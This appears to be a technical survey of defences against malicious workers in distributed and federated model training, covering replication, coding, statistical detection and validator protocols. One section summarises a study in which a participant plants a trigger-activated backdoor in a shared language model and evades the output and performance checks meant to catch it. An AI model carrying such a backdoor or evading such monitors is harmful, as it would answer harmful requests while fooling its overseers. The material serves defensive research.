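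Judging workers on evidence accumulated over many steps is better than judging them on one step, and it's the best defense against the attack in *A Little Is Enough* among methods that don't repeat any work. But it requires more assumptions. Workers must keep the same identity throughout, because an expelled attacker who returns under a new name starts with a clean record. Most importantly, honest workers' deviations must cancel out over time, which doesn't happen if a worker's data differ from everyone else's.

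### A 2026 method for naming bad neighbours

A repeated deviation is suspicious, and two gradients from the same worker can reveal it without a long record. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, used this to identify bad nodes in a network without a main node, where each node exchanges parameters only with its neighbours. During a warm-up period, the nodes train with an existing defence that tolerates bad neighbours. Each node then tests its neighbours once, cuts its incoming links from those it flags, and continues with ordinary training.

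For the test, every node sets aside some data, splits them at random into two halves and computes a gradient on each half. It sends both gradients to its neighbours. A neighbour estimates a typical gradient from the first-half gradients, using a method that resists outliers, and subtracts this estimate from both of the sender's gradients. It then multiplies the two differences parameter by parameter and adds the products to get a score. If the sender is honest, the two differences are independent noise, and the score is as likely to be negative as positive. If the sender has corrupted data, both differences tend to point in the same direction, and the score is large and positive.

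This symmetry lets the node estimate what share of its accusations are false. Suppose ten neighbours score 40, 35, 31, 28, 25, 3, 1, −1, −2 and −4. A threshold of 3 flags six of them. One score is at −3 or below, and since honest scores are symmetric, about one of the six flagged neighbours is probably honest too, an estimated 17 percent. A threshold of 2 flags the same six, but two scores are at −2 or below, so the estimate rises to 33 percent. The node uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate within a chosen limit, for example 20 percent. It doesn't need to know how many of its neighbours are bad.

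The proof assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, that fewer than half of all nodes are bad, and that the honest nodes stay connected to each other without the bad ones. Bad nodes' gradients must also differ from honest ones by clearly more than the noise. Under these conditions, a node very probably flags every bad neighbour, and the share of honest nodes among those it flags stays close to the limit. For nodes with few bad neighbours, the theorem instead caps the number of honest nodes wrongly flagged at 2(log n)³. With 150 nodes this is about 250, more than the whole network, so this cap is only useful in much larger networks. Once the bad nodes are gone, training converges to a proper solution at the same rate as in a clean network, whereas existing defences that tolerate bad nodes instead of removing them leave a permanent error.

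Zhang and colleagues tested the method on networks of 150 nodes in which each pair had a 50 percent chance of being connected. In the main image tests, 20 percent of the nodes were bad. They trained on corrupted images, added heavy noise to their gradients or sent the honest average with its sign reversed. On handwritten digits, the honest nodes flagged all their bad neighbours in all nine combinations of these three attacks with three warm-up defences. The share of accusations that were false ranged from 3.6 to 39.9 percent and exceeded the 20 percent limit in two of the nine. At 39.9 percent, a typical node cuts off about ten honest neighbours along with fifteen bad ones, which the network can tolerate because so many links remain.

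The benefit of identification depended on the defence used in the warm-up. Under the reversed-gradient attack, one defence alone left honest nodes with 10.9 percent accuracy, and adding identification raised this to 97.4 percent. Another defence already reached 97.2 percent and gained only 0.1 percentage points. Missing even a few bad nodes sharply reduced accuracy. In one setting with 10 percent bad nodes, 99.7 percent of honest nodes found all their bad neighbours, and accuracy was 78.9 percent. In a similar test where every honest node did so, accuracy was 97.6 percent.

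The method is weak against attackers who adapt to it. In the tests on artificial data, detection worsened as the corrupted parameters came to resemble the honest ones, and the experiments did not include the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. A node could also behave honestly during the single test and attack afterwards. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repeated tests would solve this. A node that lies about its gradients can evade detection even more easily by sending two that err in opposite directions, which gives it a negative score. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that both gradients come from the same corrupted distribution.

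### When honest participants hold different data

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone owners train a shared model without handing over their data. Each one trains the current model on its own data and sends the change, called an update, to the main node. Honest updates differ because the participants' data differ. Suppose nine participants have English text and one has Welsh. The Welsh speaker's updates stand out at every step and always in a similar direction, as a persistent attacker's would, so collecting more evidence strengthens the false accusation. Expelling the participant would remove the model's only source of Welsh.

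Early papers partly avoided this problem by defining failure broadly. Blanchard and colleagues listed biased data among the possible causes of Byzantine failure, which puts an honest worker with unusual data in the same class as a broken one. This is reasonable in a company's cluster, where the operator can shuffle the data among the machines, but much less so when the purpose of collaborating is to learn from data that differ.

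No method can avoid the problem by analysing the updates more cleverly. Suppose that a parameter value of 0 best fits the data of nine participants and a value of 10 best fits the tenth's. If the tenth is honest, the best shared value is the average, 1. If the tenth is an attacker pretending to have such data, the best value is 0. The main node receives the same updates in both cases, so it must choose the same value. Choosing 0.5 leaves an error of 0.5 in each case, and any other value leaves a larger error in one of them.

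The general version replaces these numbers with the share of participants that may be bad, δ = s/n, and the variance of the honest participants' gradients around their average, ζ². Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that for any training method there are cases in which the squared size of the gradient at the final model is at least a constant times

δ × ζ²

At the best model, the gradient would be zero. In the example, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 9 if everyone is honest, so δζ² is 0.9. The squared error of 0.25 is a little over a quarter of that. Longer training doesn't reduce this bound, because ζ² comes from differences in the data, not from sampling noise. If all participants have the same data, ζ² is zero and the bound disappears. This is why the method of Zhang and colleagues can guarantee an exact solution, and why that guarantee doesn't carry over to federated learning. They list differing data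 as an open problem.

Krum's error also depends on this spread. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that, for a slightly modified version of Krum, the squared distance between the gradient Krum selects and the honest average is at most 6(1 + s/(n − 2s)) times the variance of the honest gradients, where n is the number of workers and s is the number of bad ones. With 50 workers, this factor is 8 if 10 are bad and 18 if 20 are bad. Because the bound grows with the variance, it guarantees little when the honest gradients are far apart.

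Malicious updates are difficult to detect when training language models, because each update may contain billions of numbers and honest updates vary so much that they can hide a malicious one. *FedLNS* (2026) considers a malicious participant that replaces the correct next words in its training text with wrong ones, trains on the altered text and submits the update.

Excluding a participant also discards its correct results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions*, studied machines that each describe their data as a set of clusters. Suppose five machines each report four clusters, and four of the machines each get a different cluster wrong. A method that needs a majority of fully correct machines fails because there is only one, yet four of the five reports on each cluster are right. Their method matches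 up the clusters across machines and then filters the reports on each cluster separately. It needs an honest majority for each cluster and at least one machine that is entirely correct, though it doesn't need to know which. This suits models with clearly separate parts, but the parameters of a neural network are harder to divide this way.

### One participant, a hidden trigger

Some defences for language models test how each participant's model behaves instead of comparing updates. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Cloud*, examined two such checks for training that spans distant sites. The Task Performance Check rejects an update if the resulting model does badly at ordinary tasks. Malicious Output Scrutiny gives the model harmful requests and looks for harmful answers. Both work well against a crude attacker who trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

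Tang and colleagues then designed an attack to pass both checks. The malicious participant trains its copy of the model to answer harmful requests only when they contain a secret trigger. It gets past the scrutiny of outputs by mixing in examples with safe answers, so that the model still refuses when the trigger is absent. To pass the performance check, it penalises, during training, changes that would damage the model's ordinary abilities.

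In experiments on three language models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, a single participant got its trigger into the shared model. The attack succeeded 80 percent of the time, and the two behavioural checks had a detection rate of 7 percent. That rate doesn't show how Krum, SafeguardSGD or the statistical test for bad neighbours would have done. The numbers also depend on the set-up. In a workshop version from July 2025, Tang and colleagues reported a success rate above 70 percent and a detection rate below 5 percent for "a few attackers" on two generations of Meta's Llama models.

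The result still counts against trying to identify malicious participants by testing their models, because the tester doesn't know the trigger, and a model that misbehaves only when the trigger is present can pass any number of tests without it. Both checks also require the main node to run every participant's model separately, which takes extra computation and is impossible when encryption hides the individual updates.

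## From 2018: giving the same work to several nodes and comparing answers

A main node that compares gradients from different data has to estimate what an honest gradient looks like. If several workers process the same data, their correct gradients are identical, however unusual the data are. For example, a gradient from Welsh text is not suspicious if another worker gets the same gradient from the same text. Repeating the work takes extra computation, so since 2018 researchers have studied how few copies of each gradient are enough.

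### Exact gradients from 2s + 1 copies

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assigns each gradient to 2s + 1 workers, where s is the maximum number of bad workers. In the simplest version, the workers form groups of 2s + 1, and everyone in a group computes the same sum of gradients. The main node accepts each group's majority answer, which must be correct because at most s members are bad. With 15 workers and s = 2, there are three groups of five, and the main node adds up the three majority answers.

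The main node gets exactly the gradient it would have obtained without any bad workers. The finished model is therefore identical, and any existing proof that training converges still applies. Krum and the median only approximate this gradient. Chen and colleagues also proved that exact recovery requires at least 2s + 1 copies if the main node computes no gradients itself, whatever encoding the workers use.

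Their other version spreads the work in overlapping shares and uses a code, much like the straight-line example from coding theory. Suppose there are four pieces of data with gradients g₁ to g₄, and each of four workers computes three of them. One worker may be bad. Each worker combines its three gradients into a single answer, for example:

worker 1: −g₂ − 2g₃ − 3g₄

worker 2: g₁ − g₃ − 2g₄

worker 3: 2g₁ + g₂ − g₄

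worker 4: 3g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃

Each answer exceeds the previous one by g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄, the sum the main node needs, so any two answers are enough to calculate it. If the gradients are 2, 5, 1 and 4, the answers are −19, −7, 5 and 17, in steps of 12. If worker 3 sends the answer 8 instead of 5, the three pairs of workers that exclude it still give 12, while the three that include it give 13.5, 15 and 9. The main node gets the right sum and identifies worker 3 as bad.

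In tests on Amazon's cloud, DRACO was several times to orders of magnitude faster than defences based on a form of the median, which takes the main node a long time to compute for large gradients. But the number of copies rises quickly with s. If seven of 15 workers may be bad, every worker has to compute every gradient, which eliminates the benefit of data parallelism.

### Adding copies only after a mismatch

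Most of DRACO's copies are unnecessary when nobody cheats. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) therefore starts with only s + 1 copies, which is enough to detect a false answer. If the copies differ, the main node gives the disputed data to s more workers and uses a majority vote to find the correct gradient and the workers that sent false ones. It then removes those workers and lowers n and s accordingly.

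With s = 2, the main node starts with three copies of each gradient and raises this to five for a disputed one. After it has removed one bad worker, two copies are enough, and after it has removed both, it needs only one. It removes at least one bad worker after every mismatch, so it has to add copies in at most s steps of the training run. Gupta and Vaidya credit Pradhan and Vaidya with an earlier scheme that also uses a few copies at first and more after a mismatch, designed for computers that recover from faults by returning to a saved state.

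Codes can shorten the messages here too. Three workers, one of them possibly bad, each compute two of three gradients. Worker 1 sends g₁ + 2g₂, worker 2 sends −g₂ + g₃ and worker 3 sends −g₁ − 2g₃. The main node can get the total of the three gradients from any two of these answers. For gradients of 2, 5 and 1, the answers are 12, −4 and −4, and all three pairs give 8. If worker 3 sends −6 instead, the pairs give 8, 9 and 10, so one answer is wrong, but it could have come from any of the three workers. Each worker then computes the gradient it is missing and sends what the other two should have sent. The main node now has three versions of every answer and can take a vote.

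Even s + 1 copies are a heavy cost to pay at every step. Gupta and Vaidya propose checking only some steps, chosen at random. If q is the probability of a check, the expected share of computed gradients that contribute to training is at least

1 − q × 2s / (2s + 1)

For s = 2 and q = 0.05, that is 96 percent, compared with 33 percent when the main node checks every step with three copies. If a worker cheats at random in one step out of ten, its chance of escaping detection for 1,000 steps is at most (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent.

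However, such a worker gets an average of 19 false gradients into the model before the main node catches it. Gupta and Vaidya argue that training converges from any starting point, so it recovers from false steps once they stop. But a real training run has a limited number of steps and may end before it recovers. Gupta and Vaidya also suggest checking more often while the model's error is high. That would make checks rarest near the end of training, when the least time is left to recover from an attack.

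### Aspis: finding the largest group that agrees

Removing a worker solves the problem only if the same workers are bad throughout. *Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) allows for a different set of bad workers at every step, as long as they make up fewer than half of all workers. The main node tries to identify them from the pattern of agreement across the whole system.

Let r be the replication factor. The main node lists every possible group of r workers, divides the step's data into as many parts as there are groups, and gives each group one part. With seven workers and r = 3, there are 35 groups and 35 parts. Each worker processes 15 parts, and any two workers have five in common. The main node then builds a graph in which a line connects two workers if their answers match on every part they share.

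Honest workers always agree, so lines in the graph connect all n − s of them to each other. The main node searches for the maximum clique, which is the largest set of workers that all agree with each other. If there is only one such set, the main node treats its members as honest and ignores the other workers. This search can be very slow on large graphs, but for 100 workers it took Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy no more than 15 milliseconds.

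Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 falsify all their answers. Each of them disagrees with all four honest workers, so the largest set of workers that all agree with each other is 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the main node identifies the other three as bad.

Colluders can hide better by choosing whom to disagree with. Workers 1, 2 and 3 could answer correctly on every part they share with worker 7, and give the same false answers only on parts that two or three of them share with workers 4, 5 or 6 but not 7. Workers 1, 2, 3 and 7 then all agree with each other, but so do workers 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the main node cannot tell which set is honest. Under the 1967 theory, seven workers would have been enough to identify three bad ones, but that theory assumes that a healthy tester catches every faulty node. Worker 7 catches none, because the bad workers never lie on its parts.

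When the search is inconclusive, the main node takes a majority vote on each part and then the median of the winning answers. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy proved that the number of parts colluders can falsify is at most half the number of ways to choose r workers from 2s, which is ten of the 35 parts in the example. With 15 workers, three of them bad, the limit is ten of 455 parts, or about 2 percent, compared with 20 percent of the gradients without repeated work. The advantage shrinks as the number of bad workers approaches half. With seven bad workers out of 15, colluders can falsify up to 40 percent of the parts, compared with 47 percent of the gradients without repeated work.

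*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) reports tests that used three copies of each part and a medium-sized image network trained on CIFAR-10. Two or four of the 15 workers were bad, and they combined this collusion with the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Average accuracy at the end was at least 35 percent higher with Aspis than with the plain median or DETOX, an earlier method that also repeats work in groups. Results with 21 workers were similar. Because this attack is designed to make identification fail, the main node never identified the bad workers, and the improvement came from the repeated work and the voting.

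Aspis also sends a lot of data and trains slowly. With 15 workers, each one returns 91 gradients per step, which would be 182 gigabytes per worker for a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each. Training took up to five times as long as with other methods. Dividing the data into 455 parts also required batches of up to 14,560 images, compared with 480 for the competing methods, and large batches can slow learning. Aspis lost its advantage against a simpler attack that reverses the gradient, where most methods reached about 80 percent accuracy.

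The successor, Aspis+, uses far fewer parts. Seven workers need seven parts, each given to three workers, and any two workers share exactly one part. The main node reshuffles the workers at every step and erases the line between two workers the first time they disagree. An honest worker can lose at most s lines, one for each bad worker, so the main node flags anyone who loses more. Suppose workers 1 and 2 are bad and lie whenever they outnumber the third worker on a part. If the third worker is worker 3 in the first step, worker 7 in the second and worker 5 in the third, workers 1 and 2 each lose three lines, and the main node flags both.

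Konstantinidis and colleagues tested Aspis+ against bad workers that were chosen at random and lied only where they had a majority. The same workers stayed bad for 50 steps, and the main node identified all of them within about five. Accuracy was at least 15 percent higher than with other methods for 15 workers, and at least 20 percent higher for 25 workers, seven of them bad. The study did not cover the worst-case choice of bad workers. Two colluders who lied only to workers 3 and 7 would lose two lines each, and the main node would never flag them.

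### The envelope game

All these methods rely on other workers to settle a dispute. In *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024) let the main node settle it by computing a few gradients itself. They introduce the idea with a game in which Alice, Bob and Carol agree on eight whole numbers and seal each in an envelope. Dan wants to know the sum. He can question the players and open envelopes, but two of the players are liars, and he doesn't know which two.

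A majority vote is useless, since the liars are the majority. But an open envelope is beyond dispute. Suppose the numbers are 2 and 3, followed by six 4s, and Carol is the honest player. Alice claims that the first number is 1, Bob claims that the second is 7, and otherwise everyone tells the truth:

| Player | First number | Second number | Other six | Claimed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 3 | 4 each | 28 |
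| Bob | 2 | 7 | 4 each | 33 |
| Carol | 2 | 3 | 4 each | 29 |

Any of the three could be the honest one. If Dan opens the first envelope and finds a 2, he knows that Alice lied, but Bob and Carol still disagree about the second. If he starts with the second envelope, he exposes Bob, but Alice and Carol still disagree about the first. Dan therefore has to open two envelopes. Two are always enough, because each envelope with a disputed number exposes at least one liar.

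Dan could find the disputed numbers by asking every player for all eight, which takes 24 questions, but a halving search needs at most 14. He first asks each player for the total and for the sum of the first four numbers. Alice and Bob give different totals, so he starts with them. Their sums for the first four are 12 and 17, so they disagree somewhere in that half. He asks both for the sum of the first two and gets 4 and 9, then asks for the first number and gets 1 and 2. Opening that envelope exposes Alice. He then compares Bob with Carol in the same way, reusing the answers he already has, and ends at the second envelope after 12 questions in total.

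A node that lies about a total will be caught even if it answers every later question truthfully. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example in which Alice claims that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 2 instead of 10. She then correctly says that the first two numbers add up to 3 and that the third number is 3. Her claims imply that the fourth number is −4, so Dan opens the fourth envelope and finds 4.

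In training, the players are workers with the same data, and each number is a partial gradient, the gradient for one piece of data. Opening an envelope means the main node computes one partial gradient itself. A partial gradient may have a million entries, but the search needs to follow only one entry where the workers' totals differ. At each step, one worker sends its partial sum for that entry, and the other replies with one bit accepting or rejecting it. With 10,000 partial gradients and 16-bit numbers, the workers send about 30 bytes per search, while a full gradient of a million entries takes two megabytes.

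### The elimination tournament

With s + 1 copies of each gradient, the main node runs a tournament. It picks two workers whose totals differ, finds a partial gradient on which they disagree, and computes that gradient itself. It eliminates any worker that reported a wrong value, then picks another pair, and repeats this until all remaining workers agree. Each match removes at least one bad worker and never an honest one, so there are at most s matches. At least one honest worker remains, so the total they agree on is correct.

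With more copies, the main node can identify several dishonest workers at once. If s + u workers process the same data and at most s of them are dishonest, at least u are honest and give the same answer. An answer given by fewer than u workers must be false, so the main node can eliminate those workers immediately. The remaining workers form groups of at least u that gave the same answer. The main node picks one worker from each of two groups and runs the halving search between them.

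Before computing the disputed gradient, the main node asks all the other members of both camps whether they accept the value that one representative claims. It can't treat a whole camp as faulty because its representative lied, since a bad worker may have given the correct total to join the honest camp and then lie as its representative. If fewer than u workers accept the value, or fewer than u reject it, that minority must be lying. The main node computes the gradient only if both sides have at least u members, and then eliminates everyone on the wrong side.

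The envelope game with a fourth player, Frank, shows the difference. Carol and Frank are honest, and Alice and Bob lie. If Alice makes a false claim that nobody else supports, Dan knows she is lying without opening an envelope, because an honest player would have at least one supporter. Alice and Bob can avoid this by telling the same lie, but then Dan can expose both by opening one envelope.

### Trading copies for recomputation

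Hofmeister and colleagues proved that no other method can manage with fewer recomputations for the same number of copies. The theorem assumes that the workers form separate groups of s + u and that everyone in a group has the same data, an arrangement called fractional repetition. Any method that always recovers the exact gradient must then be prepared to compute at least

⌊s / u⌋

partial gradients at the main node, where the brackets mean rounding down. The tournament never needs more than this. With s or fewer copies, a group could consist entirely of bad workers, and the main node would have to recompute everything.

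For s = 6 and 10,000 partial gradients, the choices are:

| Copies of each gradient | u | Most recomputations at the main node | Partial gradients computed by workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 70,000 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 80,000 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 90,000 |
| 10 to 12 | 4 to 6 | 1 | 100,000 to 120,000 |
| 13 | 7 | 0 | 130,000 |

DRACO, in the last row, makes the workers compute 60,000 more partial gradients than with seven copies so that the main node can compute six fewer. On computation alone, s + 1 copies are clearly the best choice. They also reduce the number of full gradients workers send. For s = 10, Hofmeister and colleagues calculate 48 percent less communication than with DRACO, in return for at most ten recomputations.

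An example with eight copies and six bad workers shows why the bound holds. The bad workers split into three pairs. The first pair gives a false value for partial gradient 1, the second for partial gradient 2 and the third for partial gradient 3, and all of them otherwise agree with the two honest workers. If the main node recomputes only the first two of these gradients, it exposes four bad workers. On partial gradient 3, one pair still disagrees with the six other workers. Either that pair gave a false value, or it is the honest pair and the other six, including the four already exposed, all gave the same false value. Both explanations involve exactly six bad workers, the same kind of symmetry that kept four nodes from exposing two faulty ones in the 1967 theory. The main node therefore has to recompute partial gradient 3 as well.

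A false value is believable only if at least u workers support it, and s bad workers can form at most ⌊s/u⌋ groups of that size. With 13 copies, there are at least seven honest workers, and six bad ones can't form a group that large.

Extra copies also let the main node go ahead without honest workers that are too slow to answer, although u then shrinks by the number of missing workers. They can shorten disputes too. With 11 copies, s = 10 and 10,000 partial gradients, a tournament can take up to 290 consecutive rounds of messages while the other machines wait. The delay matters less if the main node bans exposed workers, as Gupta and Vaidya do, because each bad worker can then cause such a delay only once.

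### Other ways of assigning the work

Many systems, including the coded version of DRACO, give workers overlapping but not identical shares of the data, so two workers' totals differ even if both are honest. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) solves this by comparing groups of workers, where the members of each group can jointly produce the full gradient.

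In their example, three workers each have two of three partial gradients, and worker 3 is bad. The main node calculates the full gradient once from workers 1 and 3 and once from workers 2 and 3. The code gives worker 3's answer twice as much weight in one calculation as in the other, so an error in it shifts the two results by different amounts and they disagree. The main node then uses the halving search to find the partial gradient on which the groups disagree and computes it itself. Comparing s + 1 groups always reveals an error. Jain and colleagues proved that comparing s groups may not, because bad workers could make all of them give the same false result.

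The method works whenever every partial gradient has the same number of copies, but it needs up to s + 1 − u recomputations. For s = 6, the maximum is still six with seven copies, but it is five instead of three with eight copies, and four instead of two with nine. It is not known whether a better method could close this gap.

*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) extends the analysis to any job made up of independent tasks. Here the main node needs every result to be correct, whereas in training it needs only the sum. A majority vote is enough with 2s + 1 copies of each task, while with s or fewer the main node may have to redo every task. For replication between these limits, the number of recomputations depends on how much the workers' shares overlap. An attack like the one with three pairs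 works only if all the lying workers hold all the disputed tasks. If the assignment allows this for at most k disputed tasks, any method may need as many recomputations as the smaller of k and ⌊s/u⌋.

Suppose 20 workers sit in a circle, there are 20 tasks, and each task goes to seven neighbouring workers, starting one place further along than the last. With s = 6 and u = 1, k is 4, because four consecutive tasks have exactly four workers in common, while five have only three. The main node then needs four recomputations instead of six. Rajesh and colleagues give a method that achieves this number for circular assignments. It first redoes the tasks with the most disagreement, then looks for contradictions. For example, if trusting one camp would imply more than s liars, that camp must be lying. The saving disappears when there are many more tasks than workers. With 60 tasks in the same circle,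 the main node again needs six recomputations, so the method is unlikely to help much in training, where each step involves thousands of pieces of data.

### Where the guarantees depend on their assumptions

All these proofs assume that honest workers give exactly equal answers, which ordinary floating-point hardware doesn't guarantee. Jain and colleagues explicitly leave numerical precision out of their analysis. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that honest answers matched exactly in their tests. This was easier than it would be in a cluster of mixed hardware, because most of their experiments simulated all the workers on one machine. Where rounding causes differences, they suggest averaging the honest answers or grouping similar ones. A bad worker can then submit a false answer undetected if it is close enough to the honest ones to count as similar.

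The halving search is even more fragile, because it subtracts one claim from another. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and an honest worker has partial gradients of 100 and 0.26. It correctly reports a total of 100 and a first value of 100. The main node subtracts these to get a second value of 0, then computes the correct value, 0.26, and concludes that the honest worker lied. Identical hardware doesn't prevent this. The workers would have to add their gradients in a format without rounding, such as whole numbers. Hofmeister and colleagues in effect assume this by drawing the gradients from a finite set of values.

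The methods also need a main node that everyone can trust, with access to the data, so they can't be used for federated learning, as Konstantinidis and colleagues acknowledge for Aspis. Recomputing even one partial gradient requires enough hardware to run the model, which for the largest models means a sizeable trusted cluster.

Finally, someone has to choose s in advance. If the true number of bad workers is higher, all s + 1 copies of a gradient may come from colluders who agree on a false value, and comparing the copies won't reveal it. Random assignment makes this less likely. Suppose 99 workers are split randomly into groups of three at every step, with s set to 2, but five workers are bad. Some group will consist entirely of bad workers in about one step out of 475.

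Underestimating the number of bad workers is more dangerous when workers vote. If the main node assumes one bad worker and collects three copies, two colluders can outvote the honest worker and have it expelled. This can't happen in the tournament with s + 1 copies, provided the arithmetic is exact, because the main node expels only workers whose claims its own calculation contradicts. Colluders may still get a false gradient accepted if no honest worker has the same data, but they can't get an honest worker blamed for it. With u of 2 or more, honest workers lose this protection if there are more than s bad workers, because an honest answer may then have fewer than u supporters.

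## From 2021: expelling cheaters from training runs open to strangers

Elimination tournaments need a main node that everyone trusts. Unscreened strangers who pool their computers over the internet may not have one, and without one they have to decide among themselves whom to expel. Dishonest nodes can make accusations too, so the others must be able to check every accusation themselves.

### Training without a trusted main node

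*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022, first circulated in 2021) presents a protocol for data parallelism under these conditions. The protocol requires that fewer than half of the nodes are bad and that every node has the complete training data. A public random seed determines which examples each node processes at each step, so any node can recompute any other node's gradient.

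At each step, every node computes its gradient, cuts it into n parts and broadcasts a hash (a short fingerprint) of each part. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so a node can't change its gradient afterwards without the others noticing.

Node 1 then averages everyone's first part, node 2 averages everyone's second part, and so on. Each node sends its average to all the others. With 16 nodes and a gradient of 16 million numbers, each node sends about 30 million numbers per step. If a main node did all the averaging instead, it would receive 16 whole gradients, or 256 million numbers.

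The nodes combine their gradients with CenteredClip instead of a plain average. This rule, by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, limits how far any one node can pull the result. A node's pull is its gradient minus the result, capped in size at a chosen limit, and the rule finds the value at which all the pulls cancel. For gradients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and −23 and a limit of 1, that value is 0.67, while the plain average is −5. At 0.67, the three honest pulls add up to 1, and the fourth node's pull is capped at −1 instead of −23.67.

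A node could still lie about the part it has combined, and the others can't redo the calculation without collecting everyone's gradients, so they use a random test. Each node picks a random string, broadcasts its hash and reveals the string only after all the hashes have arrived. If a node refuses to reveal its string, the others ban it and start again. As long as at least one node is honest, combining the strings gives a number that nobody could have predicted. This number sets a random direction, and every node broadcasts one number, its pull along that direction. If the part was combined correctly, these numbers add up to zero. If the node in the example had reported 0.2 instead of 0.67, they would add up to 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 − 1 = 1.4. Accomplices can misreport their own numbers to hide the difference, but each number follows from a gradient whose hash is already public, so a later check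 can expose them.

The same random number determines which m nodes act as validators and which m others they check. Each validator skips its own work for one step, recomputes the gradient of the node it is checking and compares the result with the hashes. The nodes broadcast their hashes before the number is drawn, so a cheater can't tell in advance at which steps it won't be checked.

### What happens to a false accuser

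When a validator accuses a node, all the others recompute the disputed gradient. If it doesn't match the hashes, they ban the accused node and any node that covered for it. If it does match, they ban the accuser. A malicious validator can therefore waste everyone's time with a false accusation only once before it is banned. However, it can approve an accomplice's false gradient without risk, because nobody checks approvals.

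Some misconduct leaves no public evidence. If node B reports that node A sent it nothing, the other nodes can't tell whether A withheld the data or B is lying. The protocol therefore lets any node remove another without proof, but the accuser has to leave as well. Each such removal takes out at least one bad node and at most one honest one. With seven bad nodes out of 16, the bad share falls from 43.8 percent to at most 42.9 percent (six out of 14). Honest nodes remain the majority, but an honest node may lose its place.

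Comparing hashes also leaves no margin for rounding differences, so an honest validator could get a healthy node banned for using a different GPU. Gorbunov and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on 16 machines with the same type of GPU, but an open network is unlikely to have such uniform hardware.

### How long a cheat survives

Suppose the validators check m of the n nodes at each step. A given bad node comes up for checking with probability m/n, but the check works only if its validator is honest. Of the n − 1 other nodes, n − s are honest. The chance of catching the node in one dishonest step is therefore

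p = (m / n) × (n − s) / (n − 1)

and its chance of surviving k dishonest steps is

(1 − p)ᵏ

With 16 nodes, seven of them bad, and one validator, the chance p of catching a bad node each time it cheats is 3.75 percent. This is the 1/16 chance that the node is checked times the 9/15 chance that its validator is honest. The node has about a 2 percent chance of surviving 100 dishonest steps, and on average it sends about 27 false gradients before the others ban it. Cheating less often delays the ban but doesn't change this average. If every validator were honest, the chance of surviving k dishonest steps with m validators and n nodes would be (1 − m/n)ᵏ, which is 0.16 percent for 100 steps in this example.

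Gorbunov and colleagues tested this case by training an image classifier on CIFAR10 with 16 nodes. Seven bad nodes behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step, sending reversed or outdated gradients, large random ones, or the subtle shifts of *A Little Is Enough*. The honest nodes usually banned all seven within 150 steps. By the formula, this should take about 37 steps on average, because honest validators check the remaining bad nodes more often as others are banned. With a strict limit on each node's influence, accuracy recovered with one validator from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which required two. Two validators use an eighth of the computing power. The other defences tested, several of which had the advantage of a trusted main node, failed against most of the attacks.

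In a larger test, 31 of 64 machines attacked the training of a language model, ALBERT-large. With four validators, the honest machines banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the model soon caught up with an unattacked run. This is good evidence that bans work even against a large minority, though the test covered only two crude attacks, with one run each. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* was too hard to carry out efficiently across real machines.

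### When new identities are free

These results depend on counting nodes, and one person can register many. An attacker with a single computer could outnumber nine honest nodes by signing up under ten names, and could return under an eleventh after a ban. John Douceur described this problem in 2002 as the Sybil attack. It undermines every limit stated in terms of s, including the 2s + 1 of 1967, because the attacker decides how large s is.

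The simplest remedy is to admit only participants on an approved list. Two earlier efforts to train language models over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, did this, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). But this excludes all strangers, which defeats the purpose of an open run.

Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making newcomers earn trust through work. A newcomer computes gradients as usual, but the others leave them out of the average until validators have approved T of them. A single missing or false gradient ends the attempt. Suppose an attacker divides one computer between two names and works for the first with probability q. The expected number of names that pass is

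qᵀ + (1 − q)ᵀ

With T = 10 and an even split, this is 0.002, compared with 1 if the attacker supports a single name. An attacker's influence is then roughly proportional to their computing power, and the attackers together must have somewhat less than half of the total. The margin is needed because dishonest validators can approve each other without doing the work and use the time saved to support more names.

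Requiring nodes to earn trust doesn't keep attackers out permanently. In the example with 16 nodes, a node needs about 284 steps to get ten approvals from honest validators. An attacker who passes can then cheat for about 27 steps before the next ban, so each dishonest step requires roughly ten steps of honest work that goes unused. Gorbunov and colleagues call the scheme a heuristic, and their proofs cover only a fixed list of nodes.

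A training run can require a deposit for each name and keep it if the participant is banned. If skipping the work saves a cheat one dollar per step and the cheat lasts 27 steps on average before being banned, a deposit of more than 27 dollars makes cheating unprofitable. This deters people who want to be paid for nothing, but a saboteur may be willing to lose the money. Honest participants who are wrongly banned also lose their deposits.

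### Finding the culprit in a pipeline

In a pipeline, nodes in different stages send each other activations instead of gradients that can be compared. An error in one stage carries into the outputs of later, honest stages and may grow along the way. False activations from stage 3 might then cross the threshold for suspicion only at stage 6, where the checker would blame an honest node.

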